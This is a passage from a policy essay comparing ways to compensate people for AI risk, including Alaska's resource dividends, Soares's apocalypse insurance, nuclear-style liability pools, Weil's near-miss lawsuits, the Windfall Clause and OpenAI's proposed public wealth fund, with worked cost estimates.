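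The rule has lasted half a century because it is federal law, so a corporation with a rich mine cannot opt out. But the pool is divided by enrolled population regardless of exposure, so a region that receives no dust from Red Dog gets as much per enrolled person as the region around the mine. Spending on safety can also reduce the payments, because Teck deducts its costs before paying NANA. Every $4 million NANA loses this way removes up to $2.8 million from the pool.

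Alaska's state government pays a yearly dividend to nearly every resident from the Permanent Fund, which it built up from oil revenue. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy relief (Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Nearly 600,000 people will receive it (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026), so the total is about $720 million.

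Alaska's legislators have set the dividend each year in budget negotiations since 2017, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The 2026 payment is $1,200, about 30% below the $1,702 paid in 2024. The basic $1,000 matches the 2025 dividend, which was the lowest since 1982 after adjusting for inflation, Sabbatini writes in the Juneau Independent. The other $200 came from unexpectedly high oil prices.

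The dividend shows that a government can pay almost everyone in a large territory every year without negotiating with each of them. Neither Alaskan scheme puts a price on risk, though. An oil spill that closed a fishery would not raise the dividend, and lost oil revenue might lead legislators to cut it. Matching Alaska's $1,200 for all 8.2 billion people would cost $9.8 trillion a year, roughly 8% of world output.

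### Paying for the risk in advance

In *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, argued that a company commits a kind of theft if it endangers other people's lives without the means to cover the damage. Society normally deals with this by requiring insurance, but an insurer would sell cover against extinction for almost nothing because it would never have to pay a claim. Soares concluded that AI developers should pay the premium directly to the people they endanger, before any disaster, and that reckless developers should pay more.

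Suppose AI development carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone, and the legal value of a life is $1 million. Each person would then be due $1,000 a year (0.001 × $1 million). Paying 8.2 billion people would cost $8.2 trillion a year, about 117 times OpenAI's reported revenue. Divided equally, that revenue would give each person less than $9. The table also uses $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use.

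| Yearly chance of extinction | Due to each person at $1 million per life | Total at $1 million per life | Total at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion | $82 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $82 billion | $820 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 | $8.2 billion | $82 billion |

At the lower value of a life, an AI developer with $70 billion in revenue would owe its entire revenue if the risk it created were about 1 in 117,000 a year. The scheme would effectively ban anything riskier. Below that level, it rewards developers for reducing risk, which a fixed payment does not. A developer that cut its risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million would save $4.1 billion a year.

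The scheme's weak point is how it values a life. Economists infer this value from small risks, for example from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, but it doesn't apply to large risks. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and will almost certainly live to spend it, would not accept $1 million for certain death. One reader of Soares's post would take a 16% chance of dying for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if already worth $50 million. If everyone could name a price, a single person who refused any sum would make the bill unlimited. The scheme therefore has to use an official value, and some of the people it pays will not have agreed to the trade.

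Extinction also differs from many separate deaths. If 8.2 billion people each ran an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of dying in a year, about 8.2 million would die. The survivors could bring up the orphans, and the dead could leave money to their families. If everyone shares a single 1 in 1,000 risk, the expected number of deaths is the same, but either everyone dies or, far more likely, nobody does. The shared risk also threatens everybody's children and everyone who would have been born later, so $1,000 a person is probably too little. How much too little depends on how one values future generations, and wages for dangerous jobs don't measure that.

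Someone also has to set the probability. Another reader used an estimate from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, who put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. The reader valued the world at 20 years of its output, spread the payments over 77 years and got about $100 billion a year. That is roughly one-eightieth of the $8.2 trillion in the example, because the yearly risk is about 20 times smaller and the value per person is about a quarter as large. The reader called the result a vast underestimate because it left out the value of human life. If the risk were 10% instead, the payments would be about 26 times as large.

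Soares mentioned large prediction markets as one way for society to notice the risk. But a trader who bet on extinction could never collect, so the market price would be a poor estimate of the risk. An official could set the risk estimate instead, but would have no record of past extinctions to check it against. One critic objected that lawmakers with that much discretion could punish all sorts of harmless activities by declaring them risky.

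Soares would also let AI developers pay partly with a share of the wealth they expect to create. A reader pointed out that a company planning to keep 10% of an enormous future fortune could promise to keep 9% instead, without changing how it built its models. But requiring cash might rule out a project with a 0.38% chance of disaster and a 99% chance of making everyone far better off.

A developer can also avoid the bill by moving from a country that charges the full price to one that charges nothing. Residents of the first country would face the same risk and receive no payment. Soares suggests that everyone refuse to trade with a developer that does not pay. This could work if all the largest economies took part, but a government that wanted advanced AI for its army might accept the loss of trade.

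Soares replied to critics that the proposal was underspecified and that he was not recommending it as policy. He wanted to show that even people who dislike regulation should object to a company risking lives it cannot pay for. The arithmetic is more convincing as support for that point than as a plan to pay out $8.2 trillion a year. Soares would have preferred that AI developers had to pay or shut down without governments forcing them, but he doubted that anyone could arrange this, so he called for governments to enforce a worldwide halt to AI development as a last resort.

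### Nuclear liability: a pool and a ceiling

American nuclear law compensates people only after an accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) recounts that US companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because one accident could cost more than a company owned, and insurers could not predict the damage. In response, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required each operator to buy private insurance, up to a limit of $50 million to $65 million, and the federal government guaranteed money above that. Operators were liable even if they had not been negligent. Insurers shared the private cover so that none would bear the whole loss.

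Congress later shifted much of the government's layer onto the operators. After a serious accident at any reactor, every operator must contribute up to a fixed sum for each reactor it runs. In round numbers, 90 reactors at $150 million each would make a pool of $13.5 billion. Once claims have used up the insurance and the pool, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to help the remaining victims.

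The pool gives operators a reason to watch each other, since one careless operator can cost them all money. But it pays only people who can show damage. Someone who lives beside a reactor for 40 years without an accident receives nothing from it, while Eurajoki's residents benefit from property tax whether or not anything goes wrong.

In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed adapting this model to advanced AI. Under his proposal, an AI developer would be liable for what he called Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The liability would have three features taken from nuclear law:

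- It would be *strict*, so a victim would not have to prove negligence.
- It would be *exclusive*, so claims would go to the developer alone and victims would not have to work out which company in a long chain was at fault.
- It would be *limited*, so the developer's bill would have a ceiling.

AI developers would have to insure against this liability. Without insurance, a company with few assets could take a large risk and go bankrupt if it caused serious harm. Trout also expected insurance to help with what economists call the winner's curse. When several developers estimate how dangerous a model is, the one with the most optimistic estimate is likely to release first, and that estimate may be wrong. An insurer would check the estimate because its own money would be at stake.

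Insurers often reduce risk because doing so saves them money. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites safety training for motorists and devices that record how they drive. But car insurers can learn from frequent accidents, while an insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost no past cases. It would have to rely on technical models of how a disaster might happen, which is harder to do well.

The ceiling also limits how much insurance can do to prevent the worst disasters. Like a company that can lose no more than its assets, an insurer that has promised up to $10 billion has good reason to prevent any disaster that would reach that limit, but no additional reason to prevent the largest ones. The scheme would still make people safer where the same precautions prevent both. Trout regarded it as an aid to regulation, not a substitute for it, which seems right.

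Catastrophe bonds could raise more money than insurers alone. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them because ordinary insurance cannot handle extreme risks. Investors earn interest on the bonds but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. If the interest rate depended on a developer's safety record, careless developers would pay more. But investors would have no financial reason to charge extra for the risk of extinction, because extinction would also kill them and wipe out their other investments.

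### Suing over near misses

Because some harms are too large for a court to compensate, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for extinction risk through lawsuits over smaller accidents. He described the scheme in a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. If an AI system caused a modest accident in a way that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the worse outcomes the developer had risked.

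Weil gave the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The first risk comes to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,200. At $10 million per life, the developer would owe $83 billion on top of the actual damage. The extinction risk accounts for $82 billion of this, so the award depends almost entirely on the estimate of that risk.

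In practice the award might have to be even larger. If a dangerous system had only a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that reached court, an $83 billion award would cost the developer $8.3 billion on average. The court would have to award $830 billion for the expected cost to match the risk. Insurance could cover only a little of this, since Weil understood that current policies cover at most around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths. He wants to push insurers to find out how much more they could cover.

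A jury would estimate the risk after hearing experts for both sides. That is easier than setting the yearly price in Soares's scheme, because the jury would be judging a particular system after a particular failure. Weil does not think juries need to be accurate as long as they are not consistently biased in one direction. He also argues that neither courts nor governments would need to know in advance which precautions work. The developer, which knows most about its own system, would have a reason to find out or to delay a release it was unsure about.

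Existing US law would be an obstacle, because punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the actual loss. An $83 billion award to a plaintiff who lost $5 million would be 16,600 times the loss. Developers would also have a strong motive to hide near misses or settle quietly with victims.

Weil's scheme would make a developer pay for endangering the whole world, but the money would go to the people hurt in a smaller accident, not to everyone who had been at risk. This matters less if the aim is to make developers careful, and for that purpose the scheme is more practical than paying 8.2 billion people. However, it depends on a smaller accident happening first, because there would be no trial if the first serious failure caused extinction.

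### Victims in another country

Lawsuits also work badly when a model built in one country causes harm in another. A victim may not know which country's courts to use, and may live somewhere with weak courts and few insurers. Tran draws on the no-fault schemes that covered COVID-19 vaccines in poorer countries. Claimants did not have to show that the manufacturer was at fault, and the schemes operated even in conflict zones.

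A similar fund for AI could reach people whom Trout's and Weil's proposals might miss. Tran also considers layers of compensation like those in nuclear law, where private insurers pay first, then national funds, then a group of governments. Governments had a strong reason to support vaccines in a pandemic, but they have less reason to cover the losses of private AI developers that keep their profits, and covering those losses might make the developers less careful. Tran doubts that states competing over AI will easily agree to share the cost, and does not propose a particular institution.

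None of these liability schemes covers extinction, which would leave nobody to make a claim. A larger pool or a more generous international fund would not change that, though it could help after a disaster that killed thousands, or perhaps millions.

### Promises to share the profits

Profit-sharing can pay people without waiting for an accident. In 2020 researchers connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI developer to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The developer would sign before anyone knew which company would earn such profits, when the promise would cost little.

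Suppose the clause takes 20% of a developer's annual profit above a threshold of 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. A developer with a profit of $2 trillion would give away $160 billion, or just under $20 for each person in the world. The clause would pay nothing at present, because OpenAI's reported revenue, before costs, is about one-seventeenth of the threshold.

The clause would bind a company that signed it as a contract, but no one can force a company to sign. Enforcement could also be difficult, since a company earning more than most countries might be powerful enough to ignore its promise. Payments would depend on profit rather than on the risk a developer created, so a very profitable developer would owe the most even if it was careful, and one that lost money while training a dangerous model would owe nothing.

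OpenAI made a broader proposal in a policy paper in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists a public wealth fund and faster social safety-net programmes among OpenAI's recommendations. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, and give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* notes that this includes people who own no shares.

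The fund would pay only American citizens, as To Vima makes clear. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so the fund would leave out most of the people a global catastrophe would kill. The fund is national even though OpenAI wrote that the solutions "must ultimately be global". If it held $1 trillion and paid out 4% a year, each of about 340 million Americans would receive roughly $118. Divided among everyone in the world, the same payout would be less than $5 each.

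Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the paper was a starting point, not a prescription, so it binds neither OpenAI nor any government. By contrast, Alaska's sharing rule is set by an act of Congress, and even the weaker Alaskan dividend is backed by a fund and a yearly vote.

OpenAI's paper warns of a loss of control over AI, but the fund's payments would depend on its investment returns. Citizens would receive more if a developer skipped a safety test, released a model early and became more valuable, and they might receive less if a regulator halted the model. Voters with a stake in AI companies might become less willing to support a halt, like NANA, which depends on Red Dog's income.

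A legislature could reduce this conflict by tying contributions to safety. It might require each AI developer to put 1% of its shares into the fund every year, or 3% if inspectors found that it had skipped a required test. The rate would depend on conduct that inspectors can observe, so nobody would have to estimate the chance of extinction. The extra 2% would work as a fine, however, and a developer that expected to gain more than that by releasing early might choose to pay it.
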